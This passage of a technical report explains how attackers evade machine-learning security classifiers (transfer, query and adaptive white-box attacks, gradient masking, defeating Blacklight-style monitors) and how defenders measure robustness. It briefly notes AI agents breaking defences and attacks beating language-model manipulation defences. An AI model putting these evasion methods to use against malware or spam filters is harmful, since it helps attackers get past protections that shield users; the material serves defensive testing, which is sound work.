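| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Anthropic released these three models within about a year, and the success rate on real defences more than doubled from the first to the last. Scores on the exercise-style problems barely changed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, so anyone tracking only those scores would have missed the improvement.

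Many of the agents' failures came from ordinary programming problems, and AI systems have become much better at programming since. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences, and in 20 of its 40 failures it didn't get the code to run in the form an attack needs. None of the models tested in the earlier version broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. The models in the table are now well over a year old, so 37% is best treated as a minimum for what current ones could do. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

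The benchmark has two important limits as evidence about security classifiers. All the defences protected image classifiers, and the attacker only had to change pixels, whereas a malware author has to end up with a working program. The agents also started with the complete source code, so their scores can help estimate what happens after a leak but not how likely a leak is.

Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The agency found that AI had made attackers faster and more persistent and had cut their costs, largely because they could combine freely available hacking tools with cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the weaknesses they exploited weren't new, and the tools didn't let them do anything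 a typical attacker couldn't do without them.

A week later the agency sounded more worried. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risk for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, even though the test contained no planted flaw. The two assessments are compatible, because the November one describes what attackers were doing with the tools they had and the December one describes what the best models could do in a test. A forecast covering the next year or two has to allow for the possibility that attackers might get comparable tools.

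Neither assessment is about evading classifiers in particular. But attackers don't need novel techniques from AI to benefit here, because getting a model out of a product is mostly conventional reverse engineering. Skylight Cyber's researchers, who wrote "we are not AI experts", defeated a leading AI-based antivirus product. Even if cheap AI tools only make familiar work faster, they reduce how long obfuscation protects a model. They also make it worth attacking products that were previously too obscure to bother with.

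### Turning the forecasts into an estimate

The relevant period runs from when a model goes into use until attacks on it fail against its replacement. Retraining may not end this period, as Shan and colleagues' stolen classifier and the Chrome filter both show. A defender can check by saving attacks that beat the old model and running them against the new one.

For that period, the defender needs a rough yearly probability for each way the model could leak. Suppose a company runs a mail filter on its own servers and replaces it every two years. It guesses that in any given year there is a 10% chance that someone copies the filter through queries, a 5% chance that a configuration mistake exposes it, and a 3% chance of theft or an insider leak. These figures are invented for the example. If the routes are independent and the chances stay constant, the probability of at least one leak within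 $T$ years is

$$P(T) = 1 - \prod_k (1 - p_k)^T$$

where $p_k$ is the yearly probability for route $k$. The chance of getting through one year without a leak is $0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.97 = 0.829$. Over two years it is $0.829^2 = 0.688$, so the chance of a leak before replacement is 31%.

| Time until effective replacement | Chance of a leak first |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% |
| 1 year | 17% |
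| 2 years | 31% |
| 4 years | 53% |

The company could thus cut the risk from 31% to 5% by replacing the filter every three months, provided that each replacement defeats the old attacks. If it kept the two-year cycle, the model would on average spend about four of its 24 months leaked, assuming that nobody noticed. Halving all three guessed yearly chances lowers the two-year risk to 17%, and doubling them raises it to 54%. There isn't enough public data to choose between these figures, so the company should use the whole range in later estimates instead of relying on the middle figure.

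Suppose the company also thinks there is a 30% chance that its likely attackers could exploit a leaked copy of the model today, and a 60% chance that they could do so in two years. It should use the 60% figure, because attackers can keep a leaked copy until they have the skill or the tools to exploit it. If skill and leaks are independent, and the chance of a leak within two years is 31%, the chance that by then the model has leaked and someone can exploit it is $0.31 \times 0.60$, or about 19%.

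Leaks and attacker skill probably aren't independent, because the same AI tools that help people exploit a model also help them extract it. In the extreme case, attackers would be able to use every leak, and the answer would be the full 31%. The company's estimate is therefore between 19% and 31%, before it allows for errors in the yearly chances. If a model ships to customers, the chance of a leak is effectively 100% from the start, so the company only needs to forecast attacker skill.

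## Measuring how far an attacker gets without the model

Attackers can often evade a classifier without obtaining it. In a transfer attack, they prepare a malicious input on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target. In a query attack, they send inputs to the target and use its outputs to improve the next attempt. If these attacks work almost as well as attacks made with the model itself, a leak would do little extra harm, and the defender has little need to predict whether one will happen. If they work much less well, keeping the model secret is worthwhile, and a white-box test alone overstates the danger while the model remains secret.

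### Why attacks transfer

To prepare a transfer attack, the attacker collects examples similar to the target's likely training data and trains a surrogate on them. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the result to the target, so the defender has no earlier probing to notice.

Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the toy detector's weights trains a surrogate on programs from another source and gets slightly different ones.

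| Call | Detector's weight | Surrogate's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Delete backups | +4 | +3 |
| Encrypt files in bulk | +3 | +4 |
| Open a print dialogue | −2 | −3 |
| Load a spell-checker | −2 | −1 |
| Read the clock | 0 | −2 |

The ransomware scores 7 on both models. An attacker who may add two calls picks the print dialogue and the clock, which cut the surrogate's score to 2. The real detector's score falls only to 5, above its threshold of 4. Adding the spell-checker too would lower it to 3, so this attacker needs one more call than an attacker who knows the weights.

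Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain the general case with gradients. A model's gradient records how fast its loss rises as each feature changes, and white-box attacks usually follow it. If the attacker can make a small change of total size $\varepsilon$, spread over the features in any way, the target's loss rises by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \,\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert \cos\theta$$

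Here $\nabla \ell$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. For an attacker with the real model, $\cos\theta$ is 1, so $\cos\theta$ is the share of the white-box effect that an attack using the surrogate achieves. For the two sets of weights above, it is 0.89. Measuring the angle is quick, but it can't replace trying the attack, because the formula assumes that the attacker can adjust every feature a little in either direction. The ransomware's author could only add two calls, and lowered the real score by 2 when the best choice would have lowered it by 4.

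Models trained for the same task often have similar gradients because they rely on the same features. The formula also shows that a target with a large gradient is easier to attack with any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found that simple models had smaller gradients than complex models of the same type, and resisted attacks better. Simple models also made better surrogates. Retraining a complex surrogate on a different sample can change it a lot, so an attack tuned to it may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share.

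The experiments used handwritten digits and Android malware. In the digit test, surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it. In the malware test, the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but couldn't remove any, and simpler surrogates again did better. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, resisted attack much better than they had on digits, because a few added features rarely affect every tree. The attackers in these tests never queried the target, but they knew which features it used. That assumption favors the attacker in the malware test, since working out the features can be a large part of attacking a malware classifier.

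### Transfer against commercial services

Laboratory surrogates often resemble their targets more closely than a real attacker's could. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tried transfer attacks on image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba without knowing the services' models or training data. They used 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack algorithm, each on 200 images. Several conclusions from earlier laboratory work didn't hold for these services.

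| Laboratory conclusion | Result on commercial services |
|---|---|
| Simpler surrogates work better | No steady trend; a middling size sometimes did best |
| One family of networks makes the best surrogates | No family was best overall |
| Attacks almost never transfer a chosen wrong label | They did so 3% to 10% of the time on average |
| A larger gap between the surrogate's raw scores helps | Often no help; the gap in probabilities mattered more |
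| One-step attacks transfer better than elaborate ones | Confirmed |

The result on simple surrogates doesn't flatly contradict Demontis and colleagues, because Mao and colleagues measured complexity by counting a network's layers and parameters.

On average, the altered images made Google's service miss the right label 23% of the time, Baidu's 19%, Amazon's 7% and Alibaba's 6%. These averages include many poor combinations, so they reflect the success rate of an attacker who picks a method at random. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these averages, because they had to decide by hand which of each service's labels counted as correct.

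One of their attacks used no gradients. It randomly moved every pixel up or down by a fixed amount, and repeated this until the image fooled the surrogate or it had made 1,000 attempts. The resulting images fooled the four services between 16.5% and 39.1% of the time, more often than many of the sophisticated attacks with the same per-pixel limit. Some apparent transfer may therefore be ordinary damage to the image. A tester can check for this by including random changes as a control.

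Later attacks did much better than the 2022 averages. With a single surrogate, *StyLess* (2023) changed the top label that Google's service gave to 85.2% of 1,000 images. *S4ST* (2024) attempted the harder task of making the Google, Microsoft and Baidu services give a wrong label chosen by the attacker. It succeeded 69.6% of the time with one surrogate and 91.7% with a group of surrogates. The studies used different images and rules for success, so we can't measure the improvement exactly, but a low transfer rate from a few years ago clearly doesn't justify relying on a model's secrecy today.

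### Magika with its weights published

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied one component of Gmail's malware detection system, which, unlike an image-labelling service, is a security classifier. Gmail first checks attachments for signatures of known malware. It then identifies each file's type, partly with the neural network Magika, and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner may never examine it, so the attacker doesn't have to fool that scanner.

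Gmail was using the same Magika weights that Google had published, so anyone could run a full white-box attack. Magika examines only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file. The attack used the gradient to find the most influential of these bytes, tried replacement values for them, kept the best change and repeated.

Nasr and colleagues first let the attack change any byte, even if this would break the file. They used 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of them, and more than half needed fewer than three changes.

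They then repeated the attack on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word files, and required every file to remain valid, so the attack could change only bytes that the format allows to vary, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. With 13 changed bytes it succeeded in 90% of cases, and with more it succeeded on every file. The researchers confirmed that the malware still worked in the files from their Gmail demonstration, but they did not confirm this for every file in the test.

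For that demonstration, they got permission from the Gmail team and emailed a malicious PDF to an account of their own. Gmail delivered it, but the attack took considerable preparation. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed, so that the signature check wouldn't catch it. They also altered it to fool conventional file-type tools and removed the ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. The file still opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but a victim on another system might have to restore the extension. The demonstration shows that a weakness in Magika could contribute to a complete attack. The 90% figure measures how often the attack fooled Magika, and the rate for Gmail as a whole was probably much lower.

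### Magika with its weights withheld

The researchers next asked what would happen if Gmail used a private model instead. They assumed an attacker who knew the architecture and training method and could gather similar data, but didn't have the new weights or any secret key. To simulate this attacker, they collected 20 million files and trained surrogate models on them. These tests again used the 1,130 files and had no format constraints, so their results should be compared with the five-byte figure, not the 13-byte one.

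Retraining Magika from a different random starting point protected it mainly against attackers who used little computing power. An attacker who trained one surrogate and changed ten bytes succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for the white-box attack. But an attacker who trained enough surrogates, and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once, came close to matching an attack made with the real weights.

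| Defence | Result against transfer attacks |
|---|---|
| Retraining from a new random start | 35% success at 10 bytes with one surrogate; near the white-box rate with many |
| Different architecture | Harder with one surrogate; easier again with a varied group |
| Hidden choice of which bytes to examine | Much harder with one surrogate; over 90% success with a large group |
| Adversarial training | Resists small changes; nearly 100% success beyond the size used in training |
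| Dissimilar public and private gradients | Harder at first; far fewer bytes needed once the attacker trains more surrogates |
| Secret-keyed scrambling of the input | 20% success at 50 bytes with 512 surrogates |

Hiding the choice of bytes failed because there were too few plausible choices. The attacker could train up to 4,096 surrogates with different guesses, or save computing time by sending test files to the target and using its outputs to narrow down the guesses.

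Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to label them correctly. It made Magika less accurate on ordinary files. Without it, Magika identified 99% of these files correctly. Training against ten-byte changes lowered that to 97%, which tripled the number of errors, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to under 90%.

Another defence fine-tuned the published model instead of the private one, so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. This raises $\theta$ in the formula for transfer. An attacker who knew about the defence could use the same method to make more surrogates, and some of those were useful again.

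The defence Google adopted scrambles each 16-byte block of the input with a secret key before the model receives it. It uses one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten. Identical blocks still come out identical, so a model trained on scrambled files can recognise recurring patterns, but an attacker without the key can't easily tell what a changed byte will become. One round added less than a microsecond per file, while more rounds reduced accuracy significantly.

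This comes closer to a proper key than ordinary retraining, since the designers tested whether attacks made without the key fail. The attacker in that test knew the method and trained 512 surrogates, each with its own key. But 50 bytes isn't a natural limit for malware, since Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker can usually make room for more than 1,000 changeable bytes near the start of a file. They also acknowledge that changing many bytes, even at random, can fool the defended model. An attacker with the key and weights could still succeed. One who could query the defended model directly did better than one who relied on transfer. The defence mainly stops the published version from giving attackers a head start, and its designers claim no more than that.

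### How query attacks work

If the target returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by repeatedly making small changes to an input and checking whether the score improves. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that passes and move towards the malicious one until the target blocks the result, which locates a point on the boundary between the two labels. The attacker then tries small changes of direction to find a boundary point closer to the malicious input, much as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers did with words.

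Researchers usually count the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a security system makes some queries much more expensive than others, because a blocked input may get the sender's account suspended. They propose the cost

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

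where $c_0$ is the basic price of a query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra price if the classifier flags it. A well-known attack called HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to reach their standard for success on an image classifier, and 953 of them received the label it was trying to avoid. If a query costs a tenth of a cent and each flag costs the attacker a dollar in replacement accounts, the queries cost $1.75 and the flags cost $953. For every attack they measured, at least half of the queries would have raised a flag.

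An attacker can get fewer queries flagged by making more queries overall. If the boundary lies at one of 1,000 positions between a passing input and a blocked one, repeatedly halving the range finds it in about ten queries, of which about five get flagged. Moving from the passing end one step at a time takes about 500 queries on average, but only the last gets flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to reduce flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though one version needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries.

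Later work disagrees about whether total queries or flagged queries matter more in practice. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that stealthy attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that these also use up the attacker's resources. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. Both objections hold only if the attacker queries the defender's server and not a copy of the classifier on their own machine.

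### Detecting suspicious sequences of queries

A defender can also look for probing that raises no flags. Query attacks send many nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users rarely do. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to defend image classifiers. The system rounds off an image's pixel values, divides the image into short overlapping strips and computes a hash of each strip, mixed with a secret random value. It keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. If too many of these hashes match the fingerprint of any earlier image, it rejects the query. It compares images from all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker.

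Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks. It detected all of them, usually within six queries, and none succeeded once it rejected the queries it had detected. It also seemed to withstand attackers who tried to avoid detection, including simulated ones with perfect estimates of the gradient.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) defeated a stateful defence by using its rejections to guide their attack. Their attacker sends variants of an image with different amounts of random noise and finds the smallest amount that usually avoids rejection. The attacker then runs a standard query attack with changes of about that size, drawing a new query whenever the system rejects one. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in place, or whether there is one.

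It raised the success rate of one attack on Blacklight from 0% to 99% on a set of small images. The average successful attack took 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 against a model with no defence. At the prices commercial services charged, getting past the defences cost an extra $1 to $18 per image. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

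Feng and colleagues also defeated three similar defences, including one for a classifier that detects malware on industrial devices. Five of their six attacks on that defence succeeded at least 97% of the time. But the classifier converted each program into a grid of numbers, and the attacks altered the grid as if it were an image. An attacker would still have to turn the altered grid back into a working program, so these results show more about the monitoring than about how easily malware could get through.

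Newer systems look for other signs of an attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports better results than Blacklight against both standard attacks and Feng and colleagues' method. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a check on the order of the scores. Harmless queries, such as frames from a security camera, may also look alike, but each attack query depends on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores over time. The system detected up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate of at most 6%, and it also withstood Feng and colleagues' method. However, that method was designed to keep queries from looking too similar, not to hide patterns in the scores. Blacklight had also passed its designers' tests, so the new check still needs to be tested by someone trying to defeat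 it.

### Measuring the gap on one's own system

The effect of knowing the model is the difference between the success rates of attackers with full and limited knowledge when everything else is equal. Tests of the two attackers can easily differ in other ways. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests malware detectors against a white-box attacker who changes the numbers the model receives and a black-box attacker who modifies real programs. Both tests are useful, but the difference between their results wouldn't measure the effect of knowing the model, because the attackers are also allowed different kinds of changes.

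The tester should therefore choose one set of malicious files that the system normally catches, one set of allowed changes and one definition of success. For a mail filter, success might mean that the message arrives and the attachment still works. Each attacker then tries every file. For file $i$, let $b_i$ be 1 if any limited-knowledge attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be 1 if any attack at all succeeds. With $n$ files, the gap is

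$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i - b_i)$$

Limited-knowledge successes count towards $w_i$ because an attacker who has the model can also use those methods. The white-box attack sometimes misses these successes. Demontis and colleagues note that an attack on a smooth surrogate can beat a direct attack that gets stuck on an irregular target. If the white-box attack often misses such successes, it needs more work before anyone relies on the gap.

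The invented results below are for 200 malicious files with at most ten changed bytes.

| Attack | Files that got through |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 10 |
| One surrogate | 70 |
| 64 surrogates | 130 |
| Queries, with monitoring switched on | 90 |
| Any limited-knowledge attack | 150 |
| White-box attack | 180 |
| Any attack | 184 |

The better estimate of the gap is $(184-150)/200$, or 17 percentage points, with a margin of sampling error of about 5 points either way because there are only 200 files. A tester who stopped after one surrogate would report a gap of 55 points, between 180 files and 70. As a control, the random changes show that ten of the successes needed no knowledge of any model.

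Evaluators should keep adding surrogates until the attack success rate levels off. If it is still rising when the computing budget runs out, the measured gap is probably too large. The surrogates should also differ from the target in realistic ways. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) defines eight cases, according to whether the attacker's data source, model architecture and class balance each match the target's. In about 13,000 tests on simple image tasks, mismatches made attacks noticeably less successful. Running all eight cases also helps a defender decide what to keep private. For example, if surrogates with the wrong architecture do as well as those with the right one, there is little reason to hide the architecture.

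For query attacks, the tester should report the numbers of total and flagged queries separately, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend, so that others can decide how much weight to give each. The attacker should know everything about how any monitoring works except its secret values. Otherwise the test may overstate the defense, as early tests of Blacklight did because their attackers hadn't yet learned to use its rejections.

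It also helps to repeat the measurement with different limits on how much the attacker can change. Keeping the model secret might stop many attacks that are limited to changing ten bytes but would succeed with 50. If malware authors can easily change 50 bytes, the gap at ten mostly measures how much extra editing they have to do. The gap can also shrink without any change to the system, because anyone who publishes a similar model or a large collection of suitable training data gives attackers a better surrogate.

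## Running a white-box evaluation that finds the worst case

Even testers with complete access to a classifier have to search for the worst attack on it, and they may not find it. Ten free bytes in a program file can hold about $10^{24}$ combinations of values, far too many to try.

A search can show that an evasion exists, but it can't show that none does. Let $S$ be the share of the test files with at least one allowed variant that the classifier labels benign, and let $\hat S$ be the share for which the testers found one. Then

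$$\hat S \le S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1-\hat S \ge 1-S$$

Here $1-\hat S$ is the measured robustness and $1-S$ is the true robustness. The measured value is therefore never lower than the true one, provided that every evasion the testers count is real. A less thorough search makes a classifier look better, so developers who test their own classifier have an incentive not to search hard. Carlini and colleagues advise developers to change their outlook completely at this point and try as hard as they can to show that their own defence doesn't work.

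### Fixing the claim and exposing the system

The tester begins by writing down a claim that an experiment could refute. For the toy detector, the claim might be that it flags at least 95% of the ransomware in the test set when the attacker knows every weight and may add up to five calls but can't remove any. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends specific claims of this kind. An attack that removes a call might teach the owner something, but it wouldn't refute the claim. Because a detector that flags every file would resist every attack, the tester should also report accuracy on ordinary files.

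The attack needs access to everything between the raw file and the final decision, including any unpacking or filtering, the code that computes the features, the model, the threshold, and the rule for files that crash the analysis. Only legitimate secrets, such as fresh random numbers, stay hidden.

Getting a defence to run can take longer than attacking it. Carlini and colleagues mention that Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as evaluating them. A tester inside the company can avoid most of that work by using the production code, which also ensures the test covers the system customers get.

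### Designing an attack for this defence

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. Standard attack software usually isn't adaptive, because it was tuned on earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues suggest asking why the new defence might stop existing attacks, then changing the attack accordingly. If the toy detector sits behind a filter that strips dead code, calls in a branch that never runs won't help the attacker, so an adaptive attack would put them where they run harmlessly, such as at start-up.

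Finding the worst case is hard even with white-box access. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, all of which their designers claimed could withstand white-box attacks. Nearly all the designers had tried attacks that they considered adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defences with simpler attacks than the designers had used and no new techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own.

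Some of the designers' attacks had also maximised the wrong quantity. Even a perfect search can fail if a high value of the quantity it maximises doesn't reliably mean that the classifier is wrong. In the ransomware example, a search that maximised the share of calls also found in harmless programs might fill the file with calls that read the clock. Those calls have weight 0, so adding them would never lower the classifier's score.

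No single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. That conclusion now looks too strong, since the AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench* broke some research defences on their own. But the agents also had to work out an attack for each defence, so their success doesn't justify running only one standard package of attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models, with attack success rates above 90% against most of them. For most of these defences, the attack success rates reported from the original tests were near zero.

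### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a property of a defence that makes gradient-based attacks fail although successful inputs still exist.

Suppose the toy detector outputs only 1 for malicious or 0 for benign. Adding a print dialogue lowers the ransomware's score from 7 to 5, but the output stays at 1. The gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attack gets no signal that the print dialogue helped. The detector is still as easy to evade as before, and a tester with the code can remove the final thresholding step and use the score to guide the attack.

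Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without proof, all from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers circumvented six of those completely and one partly. They couldn't disprove the claims of the remaining two, which both used forms of adversarial training.

An attacker can get around each cause of gradient masking in a different way. If a defence contains a step with no useful gradient, the attacker runs the real defence to get its output but computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of that step. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker describes the input with different variables that avoid the chain.

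One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value in an image into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers combined this with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. But images they had prepared on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used the same images, so the white-box attack had not found the worst case. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding and cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone would have kept it at about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

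Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers' own attacks had reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

They list five warning signs of masking. Each is a result that a properly working attack shouldn't produce.

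| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| A limited-knowledge attack beats the white-box attack | A white-box attacker could have used the same method |
| Success stays below 100% with unlimited changes | The attacker could swap in a genuinely benign input |
| Random changes find evasions that the gradient attack misses | The gradient should be a better guide than chance |
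| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise success | There should be more evasions to find |

When the input is malware, the test with unlimited changes has to drop the requirement that the file still does harm. The search can then turn the file into an ordinary program that the detector passes, so a success rate below 100% means the search is broken. If the requirement is kept, a rate below 100% may be due to the defence.

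Passing these checks doesn't rule out gradient masking. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small network in front of an image classifier and trained it briefly, which masked the gradient even though every step was smooth. Attacks that don't use gradients could partly get around this. But when they built three such models and picked one at random for each query, those attacks failed too, so the second warning sign disappeared. One version of this system kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used package of standard attacks, but only 18.2% under an attack designed for that system.

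### Varying the method and the effort

Any one search can get stuck, so the tester should try several that would fail for different reasons, since near-copies of one method add little. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one attack that uses no gradients, one that uses only the final label, and a transfer attack from a model as similar to the target as possible. The undefended version of the same classifier is a good choice for the transfer attack. Testing an adversarially trained model only with the attack used in its training is also risky, because the model may have learned to resist only that attack.

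Many malware detectors use decision trees, which have no useful gradient. The tester can still copy the model and query it without limit, for instance with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters the most successful variants of a file.

When an attack fails, the tester needs to find out whether the defence stopped it or the attack contained a mistake. One way is to switch the defence off and try again, because an attack that can't beat the undefended model won't beat the defended one either. For a randomised defence, the tester can fix the random choices, check that the attack works, and then restore the randomness gradually. A new attack should first succeed against a model known to be weak.

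An evaluation can also miss the worst case by searching too little. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps to see whether more attacks succeed, and starting from at least ten different random points. White-box attacks on small images usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacking at least one defence took a million.

Finally, the tester should combine the attacks' results file by file, as when measuring the gap between attackers, counting a file if any attack succeeds on it. Two attacks that each succeed on half the files could together succeed on anywhere from 50% to 100% of them.

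### Checking the output and reporting the result

An altered file counts as an evasion only if it still does what the original did. If broken files are counted, the test can understate robustness, and the inequality at the start of this section no longer holds. The most reliable approach is to allow only changes that should not affect how the file works, such as adding bytes after the end of a program, and then run the altered files to check that they still work.

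Tools that rewrite working code need particular care because they can break it. *Monet* (2016), a study of an Android malware detector, used two such tools to make 45 altered apps. The detector caught 40, and the study says the tools may have damaged the malware's logic in the other five. A tester who didn't check whether the altered apps still worked would have recorded an evasion rate of 11%. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) describes a team that had to make its code-rewriting method more cautious, especially around instructions that affect the processor's status flags, to keep programs working.

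*Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* (2022) notes that whether two programs behave identically is undecidable in general, so no check can settle every case. In practice, the tester runs the original and the altered file in the same isolated environment and compares what they do. For ransomware, the tester checks that both encrypt the test files. If neither does anything, the malware may have noticed that it was in a test environment, and the result is inconclusive. A phishing page has to load, look convincing to a person and send the stolen password to the attacker.

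The report should show how attack success varies with the size of the allowed changes and the length of the search. The table gives invented results for a detector that reads a program's raw bytes.

| Search steps per file | Up to 10 bytes changed | Up to 50 bytes changed | Any change, even if the file breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 58% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 79% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 45% | 86% | 100% |

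The ten-byte result has nearly levelled off, so 45% is a reasonable estimate for this method. The tester shouldn't report 86% as the worst case for 50 bytes, because that result is still climbing.

Athalye and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to limit the attacker's computing time. They consider two defences equally robust even if an attack takes ten seconds against one and one second against the other. That is right for a worst-case claim, but someone running a spam filter may care a great deal whether each evasion costs a cent or a hundred dollars. It is therefore worth publishing how the attack's success rate changes with the attacker's spending, as well as the highest rate reached.

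### What certification can guarantee

Only a proof that covers every allowed change can replace the search with a guarantee. Certification methods produce such proofs, usually for one input at a time.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, built a certificate for malware files. Their detector makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes in each copy at random, and lets a model vote on what is left. Suppose an attacker has inserted, deleted or replaced $r$ bytes. If the detector deletes each byte with probability $p$, there is a chance of $p^r$ that every affected byte disappears, in which case the attack has made no difference to that copy. The share of votes for "malicious" can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. If the share starts at $\mu$ and the detector needs at least $\nu$ to flag the file, the label is safe as long as

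$$r \le \frac{\ln(1+\nu-\mu)}{\ln p}$$

For example, the guarantee covers 130 changes if the detector deletes 99.5% of the bytes, 98% of the votes are for "malicious", and a simple majority is enough. It holds even against an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited computing power. There is a small chance of error because the detector can only estimate $\mu$ from a sample.

In their experiments, 91% of files got both the correct label and a guarantee covering at least 128 changed bytes. This took on the order of 1,000 runs of the model per file. The result is impressive given how little of each file the model receives, but 128 bytes is small compared with the 1,000 or more that attackers could usually change in the Magika study.

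A certificate can also cover something other than the edits an attacker makes to a file. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) certifies a detector that describes each program with 2,381 numbers, and the guarantee covers changes to those numbers. One edit to the file may change many of them at once, so the guarantee doesn't translate into a number of edits.

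*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) sets no limit on the size of the attacker's change. It uses features that the attacker can only increase, with a classifier whose score never falls when a feature rises. The toy detector would meet this condition if its negative weights were zero. The ransomware would then score at least 7 however many calls its author added. But a legitimate backup tool that deletes old backups, encrypts files in bulk, prints reports and checks spelling would also score 7, instead of 3. Gimenez and colleagues acknowledge that earlier detectors of this kind lost significant accuracy. The guarantee covers only the transformations on their list, and that list assumes the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code.

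*CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, describes how attackers can also alter network traffic by padding packets, delaying them or inserting dummy ones, so a useful certificate has to cover several kinds of change together. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) sensibly certifies only changes to features that the attacker directly controls, but its guarantee covers only changes with a combined size of up to 0.05. If the attacker alters all those features at once, each can move by only 0.010 to 0.013 before the guarantee no longer applies, while the smallest attack in the accompanying threat model can move each one by 0.05.

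Even a valid certificate guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this label may already be wrong. For example, a detector may label a well-disguised malicious file benign and certify that small changes won't alter the label. They also warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing where not to search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted people.

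### Testing a whole pipeline

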